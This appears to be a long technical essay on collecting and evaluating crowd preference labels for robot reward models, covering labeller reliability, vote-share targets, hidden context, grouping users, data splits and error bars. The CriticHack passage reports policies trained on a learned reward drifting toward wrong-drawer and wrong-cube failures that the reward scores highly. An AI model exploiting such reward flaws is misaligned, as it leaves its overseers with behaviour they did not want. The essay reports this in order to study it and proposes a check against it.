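Their largest test used 250,249 judgments from 4,091 workers about which of two faces was older. Plain Bradley-Terry put 79.01% of pairs in the right order, and estimating the workers' reliability raised this to 79.21%. On 11,763 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read, it raised the share from 68.0% to 69.6%.

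Gold questions had already removed the worst workers from the face dataset, which probably explains why weighting helped so little. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the crowd, plain Bradley-Terry got much worse and the methods that estimated reliability held up better. Weighting is therefore most useful when workers haven't been screened.

### Another label or another pair

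With a fixed number of labels, a team can ask several people about each pair or label more pairs once each. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) illustrates this choice with a budget of 12,000 labels, which covers 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times with a majority vote.

For training a reward model, it is usually better to label more comparisons once each than to label fewer comparisons three times and take the majority. At a flip rate of 0.25, 12,000 single labels are worth 3,000 error-free ones by the effective sample size formula. The same 12,000 labels would give 4,000 majority answers, which are worth only about 1,900 error-free labels because a majority of three is still wrong 16% of the time. At other flip rates, the majority answers are worth between a third and three-quarters as much as the single labels.

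This calculation assumes new pairs are free, but on a physical robot each pair needs two new runs. The earlier formula for the best number of labels per environment also works for labels per pair. At a flip rate of 0.25, the variance is 0.75 within a pair and 0.25 between pairs. If a label costs $0.25 and a new pair costs $1, the best number is √(1 × 0.75 / (0.25 × 0.25)), or between three and four labels per pair. If a new pair costs a cent, one label per pair is best.

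The value of repeated labels also depends on the training method. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), a study of people marking objects in images, found that on a limited budget, repeated labels were worth collecting only for methods designed to learn from several annotators.

Repeated questions, which also help to screen labellers, are necessary for finding out why people disagree. If two people often disagree but each gives the same answer when asked to compare the same pair again, they probably want different things. To check whether the disagreement comes from missing information, the team can show everyone a second camera angle and ask again.

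A few heavily labelled pairs are enough for this. The measured split on one pair has a standard error of about 16 percentage points with 10 labels and about 7 with 50. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) proposes labelling some examples once and others many times. A team with 20,000 labels could label 18,000 pairs once each and another 40, chosen at random, 50 times each.

### Training on the split instead of the winner

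When a team has several labels for the same pair, it can train on the share of votes. If seven out of ten people choose A, the target is 0.7, which the Bradley-Terry model matches when A's score is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher than B's. *Binary Reward Labeling* (2024) uses this method with ten generated labels per pair. A majority vote would change the target to 1, and training would push the scores apart as strongly as if everyone had agreed.

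*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) compared these options using feedback from 50 people. Each person watched an agent learn three visual games (bowling, finding treasure, and hide and seek) and moved a rating up or down for five or ten minutes per game. People's standards drifted as the agent improved, so *Pref-GUIDE* compared only ratings from the same five seconds. It turned these comparisons into preference labels and trained a separate reward model for each person. All 50 reward models then voted on each pair of clips, and the share of votes became the label used to train a final reward model.

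People gave the original ratings, but each vote was a prediction by one person's reward model, because 50 people never judged the same pair. This way nobody has to label anything twice, but a vote can be wrong if the model learned the wrong preferences from that person's ratings.

Agents trained on the voted labels did better than agents trained on one person's labels in all three games, and in two they also beat agents trained on a reward that experts had designed. Part of the gain over individual models must come from using 50 times as much feedback, so a single reward model trained on everyone's labels is a fairer comparison. That model did better than voting in one game, bowling, and worse in the other two. Training on the share of votes beat training on the majority's answer in all three games.

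Ji and Chen also compared the full group with the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests. Individual reward models worked better for the top 15, but voting worked about equally well with either group, so a team that uses voting may not need to select people in advance.

### What a single score does with lasting disagreement

Training on the share of votes keeps more information, but a reward model still gives each clip only one score. A gap of 0.85 in score between clips A and B could arise because everyone slightly prefers A and sometimes votes for B by mistake, or because 70% of people strongly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B. In both cases, a policy that maximises the score will choose A every time, so in the second case the 30% who prefer B never get it.

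Reward models may not distinguish pairs that divided annotators from pairs on which they agreed. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models for text gave both kinds of pairs about the same score gaps, even when the models were trained on every annotator's label.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what ordinary preference training does in such cases. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, the question the labeller was answering, or a fact that only the labeller could see.

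In one example, students rate a chatbot that helps with college applications. Most of them come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of students lose 1 point when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 points on average, but answers that mention it lose 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score them lower.

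With more than two options, the result isn't simply majority rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with unlimited data and pairs drawn at random, Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. This table uses invented utilities for three speeds of a care home robot:

| Speed | Utility for 60% of residents | Utility for 40% of residents | Average utility | Borda count |
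|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Slow | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Fast has the highest average utility and beats both other speeds 60% of the time. But medium has the highest Borda count, because it beats slow every time. If the team removed all clips of the slow robot, fast would come first. So even clips of a behaviour that nobody likes best can change how the other behaviours rank.

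It also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like fast robots claimed to prefer slow robots to medium ones, medium's count would fall to 0.4 and fast would win. Paid labellers may not care enough to do this, but volunteers or companies with a stake in the result might.

The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, however many there are. A team that needs average utility would have to ask people how much each option matters to them, and a few people with extreme demands could then decide the result.

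A team can at least detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each response a range of scores, and measured how much of the variation in scores the visible text explained. In one version trained on Bai and colleagues' data, the text explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when they combined the two without marking which question each labeller had answered.

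Adding missing information to the reward model's input can resolve some conflicts between labels. If people want a quiet robot only when a baby is asleep upstairs, their labels will conflict until the input shows whether the baby is asleep. In a dataset with hundreds of environments, some apparent disagreement between people will come from differences between environments that are missing from the input.

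### Several reward components

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces one part of a reward model with four "experts", components that can each learn to score behaviour differently. A small network takes the whole clip as input and sets each expert's weight, and the reward is the weighted average. A penalty during training keeps the model from relying on a single expert.

They tested it on 13 simulated tasks with human labels, including the *Uni-RLHF* crowd's labels for walking robots and mazes. The single model in this table has the same design with only one expert:

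| Tasks | Labellers | Single model | Four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six walking, hopping and running tasks (score) | 100 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Two mazes (score) | 100 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Five robot-arm tasks (success rate) | 10 | 73.4% | 74.6% |

The experts didn't help on every task. When a robot arm had to open a door, the single model succeeded 81% of the time and the four experts 75%.

In another test, the researchers kept the number of pairs constant and varied how many people had labelled them. The single model and the four experts did about equally well with labels from 10 people, but only the single model got worse with labels from 100. When the researchers also reversed an extra 30% of the labels, the four experts kept 88% of their score on the walking tasks and the single model kept 74%.

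These results suggest that the experts help with a varied crowd, but they can't represent individual tastes. The weights depend on the clip, not on who labelled it. *PrefMoE* can therefore learn that balance matters most in one kind of clip and speed in another, but it makes the same prediction for two people who disagree about a pair. Four experts also have more parameters than one, which may account for some of the gain.

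### Separate reward models for groups of people

Representing different tastes requires knowing who gave each label. In Chhan and colleagues' simulation, 11 users wanted a hopping robot to run forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the spectral weights separated the two groups, and the minority's weights were negative. Ordinary weighted voting would then have counted their votes for jumping as votes against it, even though these users had made no mistakes. Later the robot learned to do both, the groups stopped disagreeing, and the weights no longer separated them.

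*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model for each group of people. It is meant for products like powered exoskeletons, where a company can't afford to validate a new policy for every user. Its method, PREC, first trains a shared network to predict how the robot will move next, which needs no labels. PREC then assigns each person to whichever of a few reward models best predicts their labels, retrains each model mainly on the labels of the people assigned to it, and repeats these two steps. Labels from other groups keep a weight of 0.05, so that a small group's reward model doesn't depend on just a handful of labels.

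The tests used 30 scripted users and four simulated robots. Each user weighted three features, such as posture and energy use, differently and labelled single clips as good or bad. With 50 labels per user and five groups, PREC scored 0.54 out of 1 on a measure of how well the groups separate users with different preferences, while the best alternative scored 0.27. With only two groups, the scores were 0.64 and 0.62.

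Policies for three or five groups generally served users better than one shared policy or one policy per user, both on average and for the worst-off 30%. This mostly held when Kim and colleagues altered 16% or 28% of the labels. But on the hopping task with 500 labels per user, individual policies gave the highest average satisfaction. Grouping is therefore most useful when each person gives few labels, which is likely if a crowd has to cover hundreds of environments.

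Real people's tastes may not reduce to three features or form neat groups. Separate policies also don't help when people share a robot. A robot in a care home corridor can pass at only one speed at a time, so somebody still has to decide how to balance the residents' wishes.

### Scores from different environments

Even if all the labelers in each environment agree, labels that only compare clips from the same environment can't set a common zero point for scores across environments, so they can't determine how the rally in Pong should score relative to the walker's stride.

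They can't set a common unit either. Shejole and colleagues point out that doubling all the scores and halving every labeller's reliability leaves the predictions unchanged. So if labellers are more careless in one environment, the same preference produces a smaller score gap there, as in the earlier comparison of kitchens and hospital wards.

This matters if one policy learns from all the environments, because those with larger score gaps will have more influence on training. It also matters if the robot has to choose between tidying the kitchen and folding the laundry, or if the team wants one score threshold below which a robot must stop. It may not matter if the team trains a separate policy for each environment.

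Using the same reward model everywhere helps somewhat, because if it scores a dropped cup from the same visual features in every kitchen, the penalty will tend to be similar. But a large network can often recognise the environment, and the labels then don't prevent it from adding a different constant to its scores in each one.

Comparisons between environments can link their rewards. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a paper on reward models for text, argues that responses to different prompts can be compared and that, in theory, doing so improves the labels. For robots, a labeller might compare a clip of a neatly folded towel with one of a cup that landed too hard. The question should include a basis for choosing, such as which robot the labeller would rather have at home, because the two clips otherwise have little in common to judge.

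Linking every environment to the same few reference clips produces much less error than linking the environments in a long chain. With 50 comparisons per link and a split of about 73% to 27%, each link has a standard error of about 0.3 on the score scale. Across a chain of 200 environments, the error between the first and the last grows to about 4.5. With shared reference clips, the error between any two environments is about 0.45. This takes 10,000 labels, half of the 20,000 in the earlier budget, so it is worth doing only if the team needs a common scale. RoboArena avoided most of this extra labeling because it ranked the same seven policies across many tasks, and its model estimated task difficulty separately.

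A simpler approach is to rescale the scores so that each environment has the same average and spread. This stops one environment from dominating training, but it assumes that the stakes are equal everywhere. A slightly crooked towel in the laundry could then lower the robot's reward as much as a broken glass in the kitchen.

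## Testing on unseen environments and unseen people

A reward model that predicts 80% of its test labels may have learned what people want from robots, or only what its labellers wanted in a few kitchens. To find out which, a team has to test the model on environments and people excluded from training.

### Four tests for one reward model

Every preference label comes from a person and an environment, so a test can use new people, new environments, both or neither. The accuracies here are invented:

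| Test | Environments | Labellers | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs | Known | Known | Has the model learned these people's judgments of these settings? | 82% |
| New labellers | Known | New | Do the judgments hold for other people? | 80% |
| New environments | New | Known | Do they hold in other settings? | 71% |
| Both new | New | New | How will the model do after release? | 69% |

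The team should spend any additional money on more environments, because the model scored 11 points lower in unfamiliar environments and only 2 points lower with unfamiliar people.

Holding out both people and environments shrinks the training set and leaves few labels for testing on the two together. In the earlier design, 500 people gave 20,000 labels in 200 environments. If the team holds out 100 people and 40 environments, about 64% of the labels remain for training. Only 4%, or 800 labels, come from a held-out person in a held-out environment, so the team may want to buy more of those.

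If the new labellers signed up on the same website as the original ones, the test shows whether the model depends on individual labellers' quirks. Detecting a bias shared by the whole crowd requires people from outside it, such as the residents of the care home.

Accuracy can also differ between tests for reasons unrelated to generalisation. If the model is right 90% of the time and 10% of the test labels are flipped, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If 20% are flipped, it is 74%. Some environments are easier to judge than others. For successful recordings, *Robometer*'s progress estimates correlated slightly more strongly with frame order in new scenes (0.94) than in unseen recordings from its training sources (0.92), probably because the new recordings were easier.

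One remedy is to divide the 200 environments into five groups and train five reward models, each leaving out a different group. For each environment, the team can then compare the accuracy of the models that trained on it with that of the model that did not. This takes five times as much training but no extra labels.

### Near-copies on both sides of the split

Many teams shuffle all their labelled pairs and set aside a random 20% for testing. If each clip appears in three pairs, the chance that a clip in a test pair has both its other pairs in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so it has a 96% chance of also appearing in training. The model can then do well on the test by remembering which clips people liked.

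Removing repeated clips doesn't solve this, because a clip from seconds 10 to 11.5 of a recording looks almost the same as one from seconds 10.5 to 12. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of images of data-centre hardware, a random split left 75% of test images with a near-duplicate in the training set. *Refnd* (2026) found the same problem in data on peptides (short chains of amino acids). After a random split, 1,494 test samples closely resembled training samples and 231 didn't. The random split also gave the highest scores of all the splits that *Refnd* compared.

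*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), a study of time-series data, points out that a model can pass such a test by recognising the source of a recording. A robot's reward model could likewise recognise the run in which a plate broke without learning that breaking plates is bad.

Teams should assign whole environments to training or testing before cutting clips and making pairs, and should keep edited copies with their originals. *DreamTraj* (2026), a project on predicting how objects move, grouped each recorded clip with every video generated from it, which gave 2,982 groups for 5,038 samples. Similarly, one simulated kitchen in 20 colours should be treated as one group.

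A random split is a legitimate test if the robot will only ever work in the kitchens it trained in. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of models of small drones, makes this point and criticizes random splits only as evidence about new flights.

A team can also bias its test results by using them to choose between models. If it tries 50 reward models and reports the best test score, some of that score is luck. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) therefore recommends choosing between models on one set of data and using the final test set only to report results. For preference data collected across many environments, that means holding out two groups of environments, one for choosing the model and one for the final test.

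Pretrained models may have seen the test material before anyone collected a label. About 70% of the prompts in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test of reward models for text, were unreleased questions from real users. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. Familiarity with the old test may explain some of that drop, but the new one is also harder. Models usually have to pick the best of four answers, so guessing gets 25% right instead of 50%.

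### How uncertain the accuracy is

Suppose a reward model gets 75% of 10,000 test pairs right. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 10,000) = 0.0043

or about 0.4 percentage points. But suppose the pairs come from 20 environments, 500 from each, and the model's true accuracy varies between environments with a standard deviation of 8 points. Choosing 20 environments then adds an error of 8/√20 = 1.8 points. The two errors combine to √(1.8² + 0.4²), which is still about 1.8. A 95% interval runs from roughly 71% to 79%, and the 10,000 pairs are worth about 550 independent ones.

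As with training labels, more pairs from the same environments would barely reduce the error. Spreading the original 10,000 pairs across 200 environments would reduce it to 0.7 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered standard errors* for this problem, which arises whenever test questions come in related groups. The method treats a group as one observation if its results are perfectly correlated, and gives the ordinary standard error if results within groups are uncorrelated.

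Teams can get a similar answer by resampling:

1. Draw 20 environments at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, and take all the pairs from each.
2. Calculate the average accuracy.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Resampling individual pairs would give the misleading 0.4 points again. If a few people gave many of the test labels, the team should resample people too. With only 20 environments, the range tends to be slightly too narrow.

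Comparing two reward models takes less data than measuring the accuracy of one, because both can be tested in the same environments. If one model is 2 points more accurate on average across 20 environments, and the gap varies between environments with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the average gap is only 3/√20 ≈ 0.7 points.

The average can also hide environments where the model is nearly useless. With a mean accuracy of 75% and a standard deviation of 8 points, about one environment in ten will fall below 65% if accuracies follow a bell curve. Teams should report these low scores too, but the lowest one makes the worst environment look worse than it is. With 50 pairs per environment, chance alone would put the lowest of 20 scores at about 64% even if the true accuracy were 75% everywhere. Collecting fresh labels in the few lowest-scoring environments shows where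 the model really does badly.

### Why agreement with new labels isn't enough

Test labels from the crowd that labelled the training data contain the same mistakes. In the earlier example, labellers misjudged the 10% of pairs with a hidden cup. A reward model that learned their mistake could score 100% on their test labels, while one that ranked every pair correctly would score 90%, so choosing the model with the higher test score would mean choosing the worse model.

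Even a test with correct labels may not show what happens when a policy trains on the reward. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used *Robometer* to train a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. *Robometer* scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. Training on its reward raised the success rate from 17% to 27%, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer from 14% to 25%. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success to 31% and left the wrong-drawer rate almost unchanged.

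*Robometer*'s accuracy looked good because most failures were easy to recognise, such as a robot barely moving a drawer. When the robot failed by choosing the wrong drawer, *Robometer* scored the successful attempt higher than the failed one only 54% of the time.

To explain the result, Luo and colleagues use a standard formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting point:

new share of a behaviour ∝ old share × exp(score/β)

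A smaller β lets training move the policy further. Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. If we give every attempt its group's average score and set β to 0.5 for illustration, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Both groups grow at the expense of the other failures because they score well above the average attempt.

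The effect carried over to a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8% to 24% of trials. It also depended on small details of the environment. When the robot had to stack a red cube with a similar cube nearby, training on *Robometer*'s scores raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in one arrangement. It eliminated them in two others, so a test in only those two would have missed the problem.

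Luo and colleagues propose a check before training. They run the initial policy repeatedly, sort the results into successes and types of failure, and score them all. A type of failure that outscores the attempts it could replace will probably become more common. Those attempts were all attempts in the drawer task and the correct stacks in the stacking task. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

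Crowd labellers could do the sorting in each held-out environment. But the check covers only the types of failure that somebody thought to count, and the evidence comes from two tasks.

### Training a new agent from scratch

In the usual method, the policy and the reward model are trained together, so a good final policy doesn't prove that the reward model is good. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested the reward models separately by freezing them after training and using them to train new agents.

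One experiment used 2,000 scripted labels to teach HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Some of the original agents got more training between rounds of labelling, with totals ranging from 1 million to 8 million steps. More training produced better original agents but worse new ones, even though the number of labels was the same.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the better agents supplied too many clips of good running, leaving the reward model with little information about how to get from flailing to running, which a new agent has to learn. In a separate maze-like task, averaging five reward models prevented such failures. Each model scored some unfamiliar places far too high, and averaging reduced those errors.

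These experiments used simple environments and no human labels, and more training didn't cause the same problem in a small grid world. Still, they show that a dataset should include clumsy and half-finished behaviour from every environment. A team that plans to reuse its reward model on new agents in new environments should also test it that way.

### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

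How well a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark predicts its usefulness depends on how the team uses the model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers from a language model. The reward models' accuracy on *RewardBench 2* correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they picked.

They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. The least accurate ones produced worse policies, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark produced similarly good ones. Some top-scoring reward models did badly because they had started from a different language model than the policy or learned from different kinds of prompts.

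*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) offers one explanation. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while training also depends on the size of the gap. A reward model that gives a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.50 ranks them correctly but provides almost no training signal. In the paper's experiment, a reward model with perfect rankings and small gaps improved the policy more slowly than models that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's own answers correctly. Over longer training, though, inaccurate reward models are more likely to push the policy toward bad answers.

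A reward model's test accuracy also depends on whose behaviour the test pairs show. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model on public pairs and another on the policy's own answers. The first was right on 76% of public pairs but only 59% of pairs written by the policy, while the second was right on 63% and 66% respectively. Someone choosing between them by accuracy on a public benchmark would therefore pick the wrong one for training this policy.

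In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Ignoring mistakes about answers that scored below the policy's average, which training moves away from anyway, usually made accuracy a better predictor of improvement, but still a weak one. Both this study and Razin and colleagues' mainly used another reward model in place of human judgment, so they show how well one reward model's scores predict another's.

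Results in robotics are more encouraging. *RoboReward* (2026), which introduces a competing reward model of the same name, reports that more accurate reward models led to better policies in simulation and on real robots. On two simulated tasks missing from *Robometer*'s training data, policies learned faster from the versions of the model that ranked attempts better. These comparisons involved fewer reward models, which may have differed more in quality. That would fit Malik and colleagues' finding that accuracy identifies bad reward models better than it ranks decent ones. A team can use accuracy to discard the worst candidates, but it should choose among the rest by training policies with them.

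### An experiment to test the whole argument

A test of the argument for large crowdsourced datasets would vary the number of environments, the number of labels in each and the type of labeller. With the earlier prices ($100 per environment, $0.25 per crowd label and $1.25 per expert label), every dataset in this table costs $25,000:

| Environments | Crowd labels in each | Expert labels in each | Closest published data on behaviour |
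|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,600 | 920 | Uni-RLHF: 30 tasks, about 2,000 crowd labels each |
| 100 | 600 | 120 | None found |
| 200 | 100 | 20 | RoboArena: 612 expert comparisons, mostly one per task |

Comparing the full datasets shows how best to spend $25,000. To find out why one dataset beats another, the team can discard some labels:

- For the effect of environments, it keeps 1,000 crowd labels in each of the 20 environments and compares the result with 100 in each of the 200. Both sets have 20,000 labels.
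- For the effect of labels, it compares those 20,000 labels from 20 environments with all 92,000.
- For the effect of expertise, it keeps 20 crowd labels in each of the 200 environments and compares them with the 4,000 expert labels.

If the smaller sets of environments are random subsets of the 200, the team needs to build only 200 environments and buy 150,000 crowd labels and 30,000 expert labels. That costs $95,000 before testing. One set of 20 environments might be unusual, so the team should also split the 200 into ten groups of 20 and train a reward model on each group's 2,000 crowd labels. It can then compare these ten models with models trained on ten labels from each of the 200 environments.

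Every reward model should start from the same pretrained model and use the same training method. The team then freezes them and trains new policies in 50 further environments. It needs three kinds of evidence about the resulting behaviour:

- **Measured outcomes**, such as spills, collisions and time taken.
- **Judgments from independent experts** who labelled none of the training data, on questions such as whether a grip is secure.
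- **Choices by a representative panel** of the people the robot will serve, on questions such as how close it should pass them.

If the gap in success rate between two reward models' policies has a standard deviation of 6 points across environments, 50 environments give a standard error of 0.85 points for the average gap. The team could then reliably detect an average gap of about 2.5 points.

No published study seems to fill any of the cells completely. Yuan and colleagues gave each task its own reward model, and RoboArena ranked policies. The most important cell for the argument, a crowd labelling 200 environments, appears to be empty unless Jangir's dataset covers enough distinct scenes. For text, Wang and colleagues compared sources, but the voters differed between them as well as the subjects.

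Testing would probably cost more than labelling. Training three policies on each of eight datasets, six full and two reduced, in each of 50 environments would take 1,200 runs. At 5,040 attempts per run, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments, that is about six million attempts. The main experiment would therefore have to use simulation, with a few of the resulting policies checked on physical robots.
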